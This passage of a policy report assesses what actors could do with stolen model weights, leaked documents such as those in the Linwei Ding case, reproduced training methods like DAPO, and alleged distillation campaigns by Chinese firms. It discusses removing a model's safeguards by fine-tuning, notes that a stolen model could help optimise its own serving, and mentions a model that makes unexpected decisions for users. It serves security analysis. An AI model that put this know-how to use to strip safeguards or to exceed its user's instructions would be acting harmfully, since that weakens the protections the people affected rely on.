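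The extra room for conversations came entirely from know-how, since the chips were the same, but the higher output came largely from better chips. On the same test, umans measured three times as much output per chip from one B300 server as from the pair of B200 servers.

A newcomer might well take longer than a week. Before K3 arrived, umans already had its serving software running and was processing about a trillion tokens a week with other models. But umans credits the vLLM and SGLang developers with making its quick start possible, and it has published its own settings, software changes and test results, so another provider can now skip many of the setups that umans tried and rejected.

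Serving a model takes judgement about when to use techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together. LMSYS's engineers raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to about 113 tokens a second through 15 rounds of tuning, then to about 423 by adding a draft model. When umans tried the same draft model with eight requests at once, total output fell by 27 per cent. Checking wrong guesses mostly occupies chips that would otherwise be idle when there is one user, but takes time away from other requests when there are many. An engineer who knew only LMSYS's result could easily have made a busy service slower.

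Large services still depend on people to make many choices like this. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, spreads the experts of its V3 model over up to 320 chips when generating text, according to *Searching for Plans You Can Actually Build* (2026). The paper notes that engineers configure such systems by hand, and it proposes software to search for good configurations.

AI models may also supply some of the missing skill. Moonshot reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on the chips. Moonshot was describing its own product, and it had experts who could check the results. Still, a thief with one slow working copy could use it to help speed up the software that runs it, which would make that first copy more valuable than its speed suggests.

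Skill can't make up for a severe shortage of chips, though. At umans's rate of 64 requests for 16 chips, 10,000 agents working at the same time would need about 2,500 B300s. Better tuning might reduce that number considerably, but the total would still be far more than a small group could easily rent without attracting attention.

### Adapting the model

A holder who wants a model to do something different can often write better instructions or give it access to the right documents. If that isn't enough, the holder can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the model already has most of the abilities it needs.

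LMSYS describes one of the largest recent examples. Its engineers trained K3 on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers. After 12 hours of training on 64 NVIDIA GB300 chips, K3 solved 23 of the 30 problems in an American competition, up from 13.

Those figures probably exaggerate the gain in mathematical ability. Each answer had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a correct solution that ran past it counted as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from K3 learning to write shorter answers. There was also only one run, with few test questions. But the experiment shows that a fairly small cluster can change the behaviour of a 2.8-trillion-weight model overnight. It used 768 chip-hours, which would cost less than $8,000 even at $10 per chip-hour, five times what Hyperstack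 charged for an H100.

The engineering was harder to obtain than the money. LMSYS's team had to extend its training software, Miles, to handle K3's architecture. It also built checks before it settled on a training method. One check followed a single fixed example through the whole run to confirm that the training was affecting the model that produced the answers, because the extra numbers could arrive intact in the right place and still have no effect if the serving software did not apply them. Miles now supports K3, so the next team that adapts the model can start from there. Someone with a stolen model of unfamiliar design would have to do this work alone.

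Choosing what to train on can be harder. Mathematics is easier to train on because a program can check the answers. If only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one, the holder of the weights needs that expert or a good collection of examples. For instance, a criminal group that wanted to improve a model's help with laboratory work would have trouble judging its answers because the group would lack the necessary expertise.

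Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who holds a model's weights can also train away its built-in safeguards with little cost or effort. Licence terms also offer limited protection against adaptation. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for military purposes in China, although the licence prohibited it.

### How a stolen copy ages

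A developer can fix faults in a model that it hosts, retrain it and eventually replace it with a better one, but a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. Zhang notes that once weights leave a developer's hands, the developer can no longer update safety filters, withdraw access or monitor use.

A search tool can give an old model information about recent events, but the model's known faults are harder to deal with. Moonshot warns, for example, that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the instructions are ambiguous. Someone with an old copy can write stricter instructions or fine-tune the model, but wouldn't receive any correction the developer makes in later versions.

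The serving software also needs maintenance. In September 2026, two months after K3's release, developers were still adding improvements and warnings to vLLM's public instructions for the model, which benefits all of its users. Anyone secretly holding a closed model would have to keep their own software working on new chips and could hardly ask for help in public.

A new version of a model may also need new serving software. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which changes the attention mechanism again, and vLLM had to add support for it. A thief who wanted to keep up with a closed developer would have to steal each new set of weights and perhaps adapt the software each time. Fine-tuning done on the old copy might not carry over to the new one.

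Newer models soon left little reason to prefer either of the early leaked ones. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the stronger Llama 2 for anyone to download. Llama 3 came out less than three months after the Miqu leak, and its 70-billion-weight version was better than Miqu.

How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on why it was stolen. A firm that planned to sell access to it would lose customers once something better was cheaply available. A hacking group's copy would keep its abilities, but the group would have fewer easy targets as defenders used newer models to find and fix flaws. For other harmful uses, a model that was good enough when stolen may stay good enough for years.

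### What each kind of actor could do

The following estimates are for a closed model of about K3's size. They assume that the actor already has the weights.

**A small group** with one capable engineer could probably run the model within a week if public software already supports the design or the group has the developer's serving code. Renting a cluster like Hyperstack's for that week would cost about $11,000. The cluster could handle a few slow conversations at a time, and its owner might discover what the group was using it for. With neither public software support nor the serving code, a week would probably not be enough for a design as new as K3's, which took several expert teams to support even with Moonshot's help.

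With a year, the group would have a reasonable chance of solving the software problem, perhaps with help from other AI models, and could afford some fine-tuning. Running the same cluster all year would cost about $560,000. Aum Shinrikyo spent around $10 million on its weapons, so a well-funded group could cover that cost. However, it would struggle to get enough chips to run thousands of agents.

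**A state or firm with money and chips but no AI laboratory** could have a model of a familiar design running within a week, on better hardware and in several copies. If it hired people with experience like that of umans's engineers, it could serve dozens of users almost as quickly. Within a year it could probably run a service for thousands of staff and adapt the model to its own documents and tasks. It would struggle most with failures that no public guide covered, particularly if it couldn't tell the people it hired where the model came from.

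**A state with its own AI laboratories** has engineers who have already written serving software for large models. They might get even an unfamiliar design running within a week, and very likely would within a few months. Over a year, they could fine-tune the model extensively and use it as widely as their chip supply allowed. The theft would be worth most in the first few months, before the state's own models caught up.

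## Written recipes without their authors: the Google trade-secret case and attempts to repeat DeepSeek-R1

Stolen weights are a finished product, but people with only a written method must build the model themselves and work out whatever the method omits. The difficulty of doing this is easiest to judge when outsiders try it, as several groups did after DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model in January 2025. A theft of documents from Google is weaker evidence, because there is no sign that anyone built anything from them.

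### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on the software that lets large numbers of AI chips run together in a data centre. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied material into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The government's total was 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to the Courthouse News article *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

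Those documents described Google's AI supercomputers in detail. Some covered Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, including its instruction set and internal specifications. Others covered the machines that hold the chips, the software that divides work among thousands of them, and a custom network card. Similar documents described the systems Google had built around graphics processors bought from another company. None of the seven categories in the indictment covered model weights or training methods. The files would have helped someone build a computer for training AI, but that person would still have needed to know how to train a model.

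In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That November he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. He claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a platform with tens of thousands of chips.

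In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding also had to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

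### Files that nobody tested

The expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the files were. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it, according to The Wire China's account of the trial.

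Each side had chosen its own experts, and the verdict did not settle whether the documents were enough to build from. To find a trade secret, the jury had to decide whether the information was secret, protected and valuable because it was secret. A document can meet that test even if no one could build anything from it alone.

As far as the evidence shows, Zhisuan never tested the files in practice. Ding incorporated the company in October 2023 and hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee. The FBI searched his home in January 2024. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

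Even if Zhisuan had tried and failed, the reason might have been lack of money rather than lack of know-how. Earlier in 2023 Ding and Rongshu's chairman had looked for $5 million to $8 million to start the project. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged for older chips in 2026, $8 million would rent 10,000 chips for about 17 days. Ding had also worked at Google for more than four years, so he was not relying on the files alone. A better test would give the same files to engineers who had never worked at Google.

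The trial produced a few hints about how Chinese companies and investors valued experience compared with documents. A recruiter passed on one company's worry that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere because Google's systems were so self-contained. Another company thought Ding had too little experience developing graphics processors. An investment firm wanted more detail on implementation before judging whether his plan was feasible. When Rongshu's chairman asked him to brief the software team about an internal Google library, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

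Ding's lawyers also said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents. They were trying to show that Google had not kept its secrets properly, and employees who could open a document had not necessarily read it. But if the figure is right, far more people at Google had access to these documents than could presumably have built such a system.

### DeepSeek's published method

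R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, often at great length, before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training, and DeepSeek released its weights for anyone to download. The company also released R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, and six smaller models.

The main training method, group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program rates each answer relative to the group as (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

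Suppose the model writes 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and the program scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common failure.

Guo and colleagues gave the equations and some useful warnings. For example, they avoided using a second neural network to score the answers, because a model may learn to exploit that network's weaknesses. But their description of the algorithm left out the values of two settings: the limit on how much a single update can change the model, and the setting that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

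### The missing seventeen points

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a team from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. DeepSeek had applied its own reinforcement learning to the same model and scored 47 per cent. The team's first run with the plain published method scored only 30 per cent.

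Other groups had met similar difficulties, and Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details. They looked for the causes and added five changes, one after another:

| Change | Problem it addressed | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain method) | | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning lost marks just for being long | 36 |
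| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | The model's answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Add a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit | The model needed a reason to avoid excessive length | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Replace problems the model always or never solves | These problems gave it nothing to learn from | 50 |

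The team's second change was to raise the upper limit on how much one update could change a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.28, leaving the lower limit alone. The standard limit was usually a fifth of the token's current probability in either direction. This let a token that the model already chose 90 per cent of the time rise to 100 per cent, but one that it chose 1 per cent of the time could rise only to 1.2 per cent. Unusual lines of reasoning therefore had little chance to spread, even when they worked.

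The last change follows from the formula. If the 16 answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, every score equals the group average and the formula gives zero for each answer. As the model improved, it got all 16 answers right on more problems, so a growing share of each batch was wasted. The team therefore kept drawing problems until the batch contained only those with both right and wrong answers.

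The final score of 50 beat DeepSeek's 47 in half as many training steps. Each step took extra computing, though, because replacing the uninformative problems meant generating more answers. The paper came out on 17 March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's, although the team may already have been working on similar methods.

The table shows the size of the whole gap more reliably than the value of each change. Yu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, so the last one might have added fewer than eight points without the others. They averaged scores over 32 attempts at the examination, which reduces the effect of luck, but it has only 30 questions, so a gain of one or two points is less than one extra question solved.

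DeepSeek knew about at least one of these problems. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits an engineer, Zhibin Gou, with proposing a large clipping limit (the setting that the DAPO team had raised) and helping to show that it mattered. DeepSeek could therefore have printed the setting's value in the original description.

### Details left out and skill that resists writing

Most of what the DAPO team lacked at first was ordinary information, such as the number 0.28 or a rule for discarding problems, which anyone can copy without understanding how the team arrived at it. Yu and colleagues released their algorithm, training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, so the next group did not have to repeat the search. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational, and one competent group was enough to find it and write it down for everyone else.

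A thief might not even need that help. A paper can leave out a setting, but a training program can't run without a value for it, so someone who stole DeepSeek's code and configuration files would probably have had the clipping limit on the first day. Ding's files were mostly specifications and design documents, which can have gaps, as papers can.

The DAPO team found other parts of the work harder to put into instructions. Small changes in the data or settings could grow during training into large differences in the result, and changes the team had good reason to expect would help often turned out differently. So the engineers watched several measurements as the model trained, including the length of its answers and how varied they were. They published the list of measurements, but interpreting them takes judgement. For instance, variety has to stay within "an appropriate range", and answers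 can stop getting longer for long periods even when a run is going well. Rising scores on the training problems often had little to do with accuracy on new ones.

A newcomer can copy the list of measurements immediately, but probably needs to do a few runs to learn when the measurements are a reason to stop one. The DAPO team's published curves help with this, as the K2 Team's checkpoints do in pretraining, but only if the newcomer's model and task are close to the DAPO team's.

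### How far the gap closes, and for whom

Finding the missing details took unusual skill. Several members of the DAPO team had helped write verl, the training software they used, and five had recently written a separate paper on why a related method collapses when a model writes long answers. A group without that background might have seen the score of 30 and not known where to look. The DAPO result is therefore good evidence that a strong laboratory can fill the gaps in a rival's paper within months, but not that a weak one could.

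Using the released code should take much less skill than discovering what belonged in it, but the DAPO experiment did not test that either. Testing it would mean giving the release to engineers who had never trained a reasoning model and seeing whether they reached 50. The engineers would also need plenty of chips. Each round of training began with 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and an answer could run to 20,480 tokens, so one round could require up to 168 million tokens before the team discarded any problems. For a small group, getting enough chips could easily be a bigger obstacle than the missing details.

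Other groups also benefit only if the group that fills the gap publishes the answer. ByteDance, a commercial company, could have kept the five changes secret, leaving each competitor to rediscover them. A state laboratory that worked out a stolen method would have even less reason to share its findings.

It is less clear that the same thing would happen with a frontier model. The DAPO team matched a side experiment of DeepSeek's, with a model far weaker than R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on the same examination. R1 has 671 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek's list of contributions credits Daya Guo with work on keeping reinforcement learning stable in models of that kind, and names three people who oversaw the final phase of training and monitored its progress. The DAPO team's model was smaller and simpler, so the team did not have to solve that stability problem, and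 its mistakes would have cost much less. A laboratory that needed to try five corrections on a frontier-scale run might afford only one or two.

Mathematics was also a favourable task, and the DAPO team made automatic checking even easier by rewriting problems so that every answer was a whole number. Yu and colleagues expected their method to transfer readily to other tasks but tested it only on mathematics. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took so long, and it had no reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing. In those areas a laboratory needs to know how to build good tasks and graders as well as which settings to use, and the DAPO release offers little help with building them.

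These limits matter most to a state or firm that has money but no experienced laboratory. It could use the DAPO release to learn the method on a small model, but would then have to work out for itself what changes at a larger scale. A state with strong laboratories would face the same problems, but its researchers would already have solved similar ones.

DeepSeek had already made the missing details almost irrelevant to anyone who mainly wanted a good small reasoning model. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, without reinforcement learning, on reasoning generated by R1. It scored 72.6 per cent on the examination, more than 20 points above what either team had achieved by applying reinforcement learning to the same model. Because R1's weights could be downloaded, other developers could generate similar training text themselves.

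## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

DeepSeek used distillation when it trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer can do this without the stronger model's weights, by sending questions to a commercial service and saving the answers. In 2026 American AI companies and security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing so on a very large scale. If the accusers are right about how much the firms gained, a laboratory can acquire much of a frontier model's ability without its weights, its documents or the people who made it.

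### From questions to a trained model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The developer picks an ability, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares many thousands of tasks that exercise it. The developer then sends these tasks to the teacher and stores the replies, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning from users because it is so useful for training.

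The developer then filters the replies. It can run a bug fix to see whether it works, but it needs some other way to judge an essay or a legal analysis. Finally, it adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The usual measure of error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. If training raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, the error falls from about 1.61 to about 0.22.

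A company that distils its own model can learn more from each answer than an outsider can. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the company may have the teacher model's internal probabilities. If the teacher gave one word a 60 per cent chance and another 35 per cent, the company can train the student model on both figures, while an outsider sees only the word that came out.

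The teacher can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps with tasks that no simple program can check. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works. Developers also use teachers to write practice tasks and to remove errors from training data.

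The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task the student's developer sampled, and to some extent on similar ones. It has to be a capable model already, because a collection of bug fixes is far too small to replace pretraining. The answers also contain little information about how the teacher became good, and nothing about how its developer chose the pretraining data, kept a large run stable or divided the work among chips. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over, since a developer can copy an ability without the refusals that went with it.

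### What the companies and agencies alleged

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million more between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

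| Firm | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | about 28.8 million | Reasoning by AI agents, software engineering, long tasks |

That same February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name the firm responsible. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was alleging five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, and attributing 151 million of them to Alibaba. Better detection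 could explain some of the increase.

These counts come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses. SCSP, a think tank that favours a firm response, treats them as the provider's allegations rather than verified counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The alleged conduct would breach the American companies' terms of service, and Toner (2026) described such a breach to a Senate committee as a contractual violation.

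In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, and wrote that it made building a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, though they did not say by how much.

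### Does the volume support the word "core"?

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI has estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot of text for post-training, but only 1 to 3 per cent of the 15.1 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage of the K2 Team's largest model, so the firms must have got most of their pretraining data elsewhere.

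CNAS compares Lambert's figures with the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of Lambert's total would exceed that by orders of magnitude, but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much. The three firms also did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If each firm's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek got at most about 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax got more than 100 billion. On these numbers, the word "core" fits MiniMax much better than DeepSeek, although Anthropic can count only what it detected on its own service.

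The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used outputs from those two models only in later versions.

### How China responded

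Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian pointed out that developers everywhere use distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate. It objects to using false accounts to copy a competitor, which Tian's argument does not address.

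In April the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models. A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, particularly its open-weight models. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

### Copying as a substitute for know-how

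One explanation for the campaigns is that Chinese laboratories copy outputs because they don't know how to produce the same abilities themselves. CNAS argues that well-run firms in a very competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble without some benefit. It quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan researcher, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, identifies the main target as step-by-step reasoning, which Cheung considers the most expensive ability to build.

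DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B shows how far copying can replace skill. Training on R1's reasoning produced a much better model than the DAPO team got from reinforcement learning and five carefully diagnosed corrections. A developer that copies good answers can skip much of that diagnosis. If it also uses the model it copies as a grader, it can avoid some of the work of designing reliable scores for tasks that no program can check.

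A lab can also gain skill by using a rival's model directly. The agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its internal software. An engineer who gets working training software from Claude obtains some of the know-how that would otherwise have come from a more experienced colleague. This isn't distillation, because it doesn't require training a model on Claude's outputs.

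CNAS also notes that China has few companies like Scale AI, which sells American developers training data written by experts. A laboratory might therefore turn to Claude because it can't easily buy good examples at home, rather than because its engineers lack skill in building models.

### What a laboratory needs to use the data

The other explanation is that distillation mainly helps laboratories that are already good. A laboratory has to decide which abilities to sample, recognise bad answers, and mix the new data with the old without making the model worse at something else. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain probably depends on how well a laboratory can integrate the data. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, which would make this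 skill more important, because a laboratory that couldn't spot the altered replies would train on them.

MiniMax seems to have had this kind of organisation. Anthropic detected its campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. To switch that quickly, MiniMax presumably had tasks ready and a process in place for handling the replies.

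The accused firms have also published engineering work that they could not have learned from a rival's outputs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave several examples to a congressional committee. DeepSeek designed a form of attention that reduces the computing and memory needed for long texts, and other Chinese laboratories adopted it. Moonshot developed a different form that handles up to a million tokens, and trained one of its models to work at 4-bit precision. Chan concluded that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese laboratories' progress.

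Kimi K3's design supports his view, because it was new enough to need rebuilt serving software. Even if Claude's answers made K3 better at programming, Moonshot did not learn from them how to build or train a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

The firms' published engineering can't show that they have every skill they need. A laboratory could be excellent at making models efficient but poor at teaching them to carry out long tasks. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, where one would expect such a gap. But customers also want these abilities most, so a firm with no gap might have sampled the same things to save time.

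### Distillation also saves computing power

Both explanations concern know-how, but a shortage of chips also gives a skilled laboratory a reason to distil. Suppose its model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, while the teacher model solves it once in two. To find one good solution by reinforcement learning, the laboratory's model has to write about 100 answers, whereas the teacher needs about two and runs on its owner's chips. The laboratory still needs its own chips to train on the results, so Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation.

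Chan describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with limited computing power. Their budgets are much smaller than the largest American companies' budgets. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study for Epoch AI by Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models on NVIDIA chips, and for another job it gave priority to people who knew the Chinese alternatives. Moonshot was recruiting staff to obtain both cloud computing and data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often run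 models on domestic chips but rarely pretrain large models on them.

These vacancies show that the firms were working hard to get computing power. They don't show how much the firms had, or that computing power was their biggest shortage, since American laboratories hire for data centres too. Wu and colleagues also found nothing in the advertisements about renting chips abroad, which turned out to be important to Moonshot.

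In their job advertisements, the Chinese firms asked technical applicants for an average of at least 1.6 years of previous work, compared with 5.5 years at American laboratories. Part of the gap comes from counting posts for new graduates as zero. Among postings that stated a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering vacancies were for campus recruits. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his firm hires for ability rather than experience.

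These firms' willingness to hire beginners suggests that they have enough experienced staff to teach them. If missing know-how were holding the firms back, one might expect them to insist on people who already had it. But hiring beginners could also mean that experienced candidates are too scarce to be worth advertising for, or that the firms recruit them privately. The Chinese government also encourages campus recruitment, which would lower the average experience the firms ask for, whatever they needed. As a further sign that the skill is no longer rare in China, Wu and colleagues mention that Meituan, best known for delivering food, has built its own mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights.

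### Moonshot's forecast and Z.AI's delay

More direct evidence about computing power came in November 2026. On 19 November, a US rule began requiring licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. A week later, unnamed people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

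Moonshot would have the same engineers and methods after losing those chips, so if its releases then took twice as long, computing power would be a tighter limit on its pace than know-how. But the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and a company facing a new restriction has some reason to stress the damage. Over several years, the engineers might also gain less skill, because they would practice on half as many large training runs.

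Z.AI's experience allows a rough comparison between safeguards against distillation and limits on computing. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. One person said that better safeguards were part of the reason it missed that date, and that it then hoped to finish by the end of the year. The new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards would then have contributed to a delay of about a month, and the loss of chips could add up to three months, or possibly longer. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the safeguards may also have slowed the work before Z.AI set its November target.

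The delay still gives some support to the view that Chinese firms depend on copied outputs, since a laboratory that could easily produce equally good data itself would not have had to wait. But while its bigger project was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Z.AI could evidently still make progress through its own engineering.

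The evidence suggests that the strongest Chinese laboratories know how to build large models and use distillation mainly to save chips, expert data and time, though they may well lack some post-training skills. A state or firm without an experienced laboratory could fine-tune an existing open-weight model on a teacher's answers, which is far easier than discovering a training method, but it would have trouble judging the answers or fixing a run that went wrong. A small group might not bother because, as CNAS points out, once one developer has copied the abilities, others can distil freely from its model, or simply download it if the weights are public.

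### What would settle the question

The cleanest test of distillation's effect would be to train a Chinese laboratory's model twice, with and without the distilled data but otherwise under identical conditions. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which might be because coding is easier to distil or because the firms chose to focus their limited resources on it.

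A more practical test is to watch what happens after American companies block distillation effectively. If the laboratories lack the know-how to make comparable data, they should fall further behind and stay there, especially in reasoning, coding and tool use. If they have been distilling mostly for convenience, they should lose ground for a few months and then recover as they build their own tasks and graders.

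The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the restrictions on chips and on copying reached Chinese firms at almost the same time, which makes this test harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Analysts could not tell from a lag of that size alone which restriction had caused it, so they would have to compare firms that the two restrictions affected to different degrees. ByteDance, for example, is not among the six firms that the agencies accused, but it is also much richer than Moonshot or Z.AI, so the comparison would need to allow for its larger supply of chips.

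Researchers could run a small experiment to test whether distillation requires experience in training large models. They would collect answers from an open-weight teacher whose licence allows it, then give the same answers, student model and chips to an experienced laboratory and to capable engineers who had never trained a large model. If both groups produced equally good models, distillation would be replacing know-how. If the experienced group did much better, a rival with the same copied data but no experienced engineers would still be some way behind a laboratory that had them.

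## Researchers who change employer or country

If know-how is held by people, it should move with them when they change jobs. The laser builders in Collins's study learned mainly through visits and exchanges of staff, and hiring an experienced engineer is like having such a visitor permanently. A company that recruits from a frontier developer should therefore improve faster than its money, chips and reading alone would allow, especially in the work its recruits used to do.

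It is hard to test how much know-how a researcher brings to a new employer. A firm that hires a famous researcher has usually just decided to spend much more on AI, so new chips and dozens of other recruits arrive at about the same time.

### Wu Yonghui at ByteDance

In February 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for 17 years. The Information described him as a vice president and one of the key researchers in charge of Google's Gemini models. He became head of foundational research at Seed, the ByteDance division that builds its models, and reported to the chief executive. According to TechNode (2025), several technical leaders who had reported to Zhu Wenjia, who was running Seed at the time, now reported to Wu.

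Seed was already a strong laboratory. In 2024 it released verl, the training software behind DAPO, and published a new way for a model's layers to pass information to one another, which DeepSeek later extended. The DAPO paper came out three weeks after the news of Wu's appointment, too soon for him to have contributed much.

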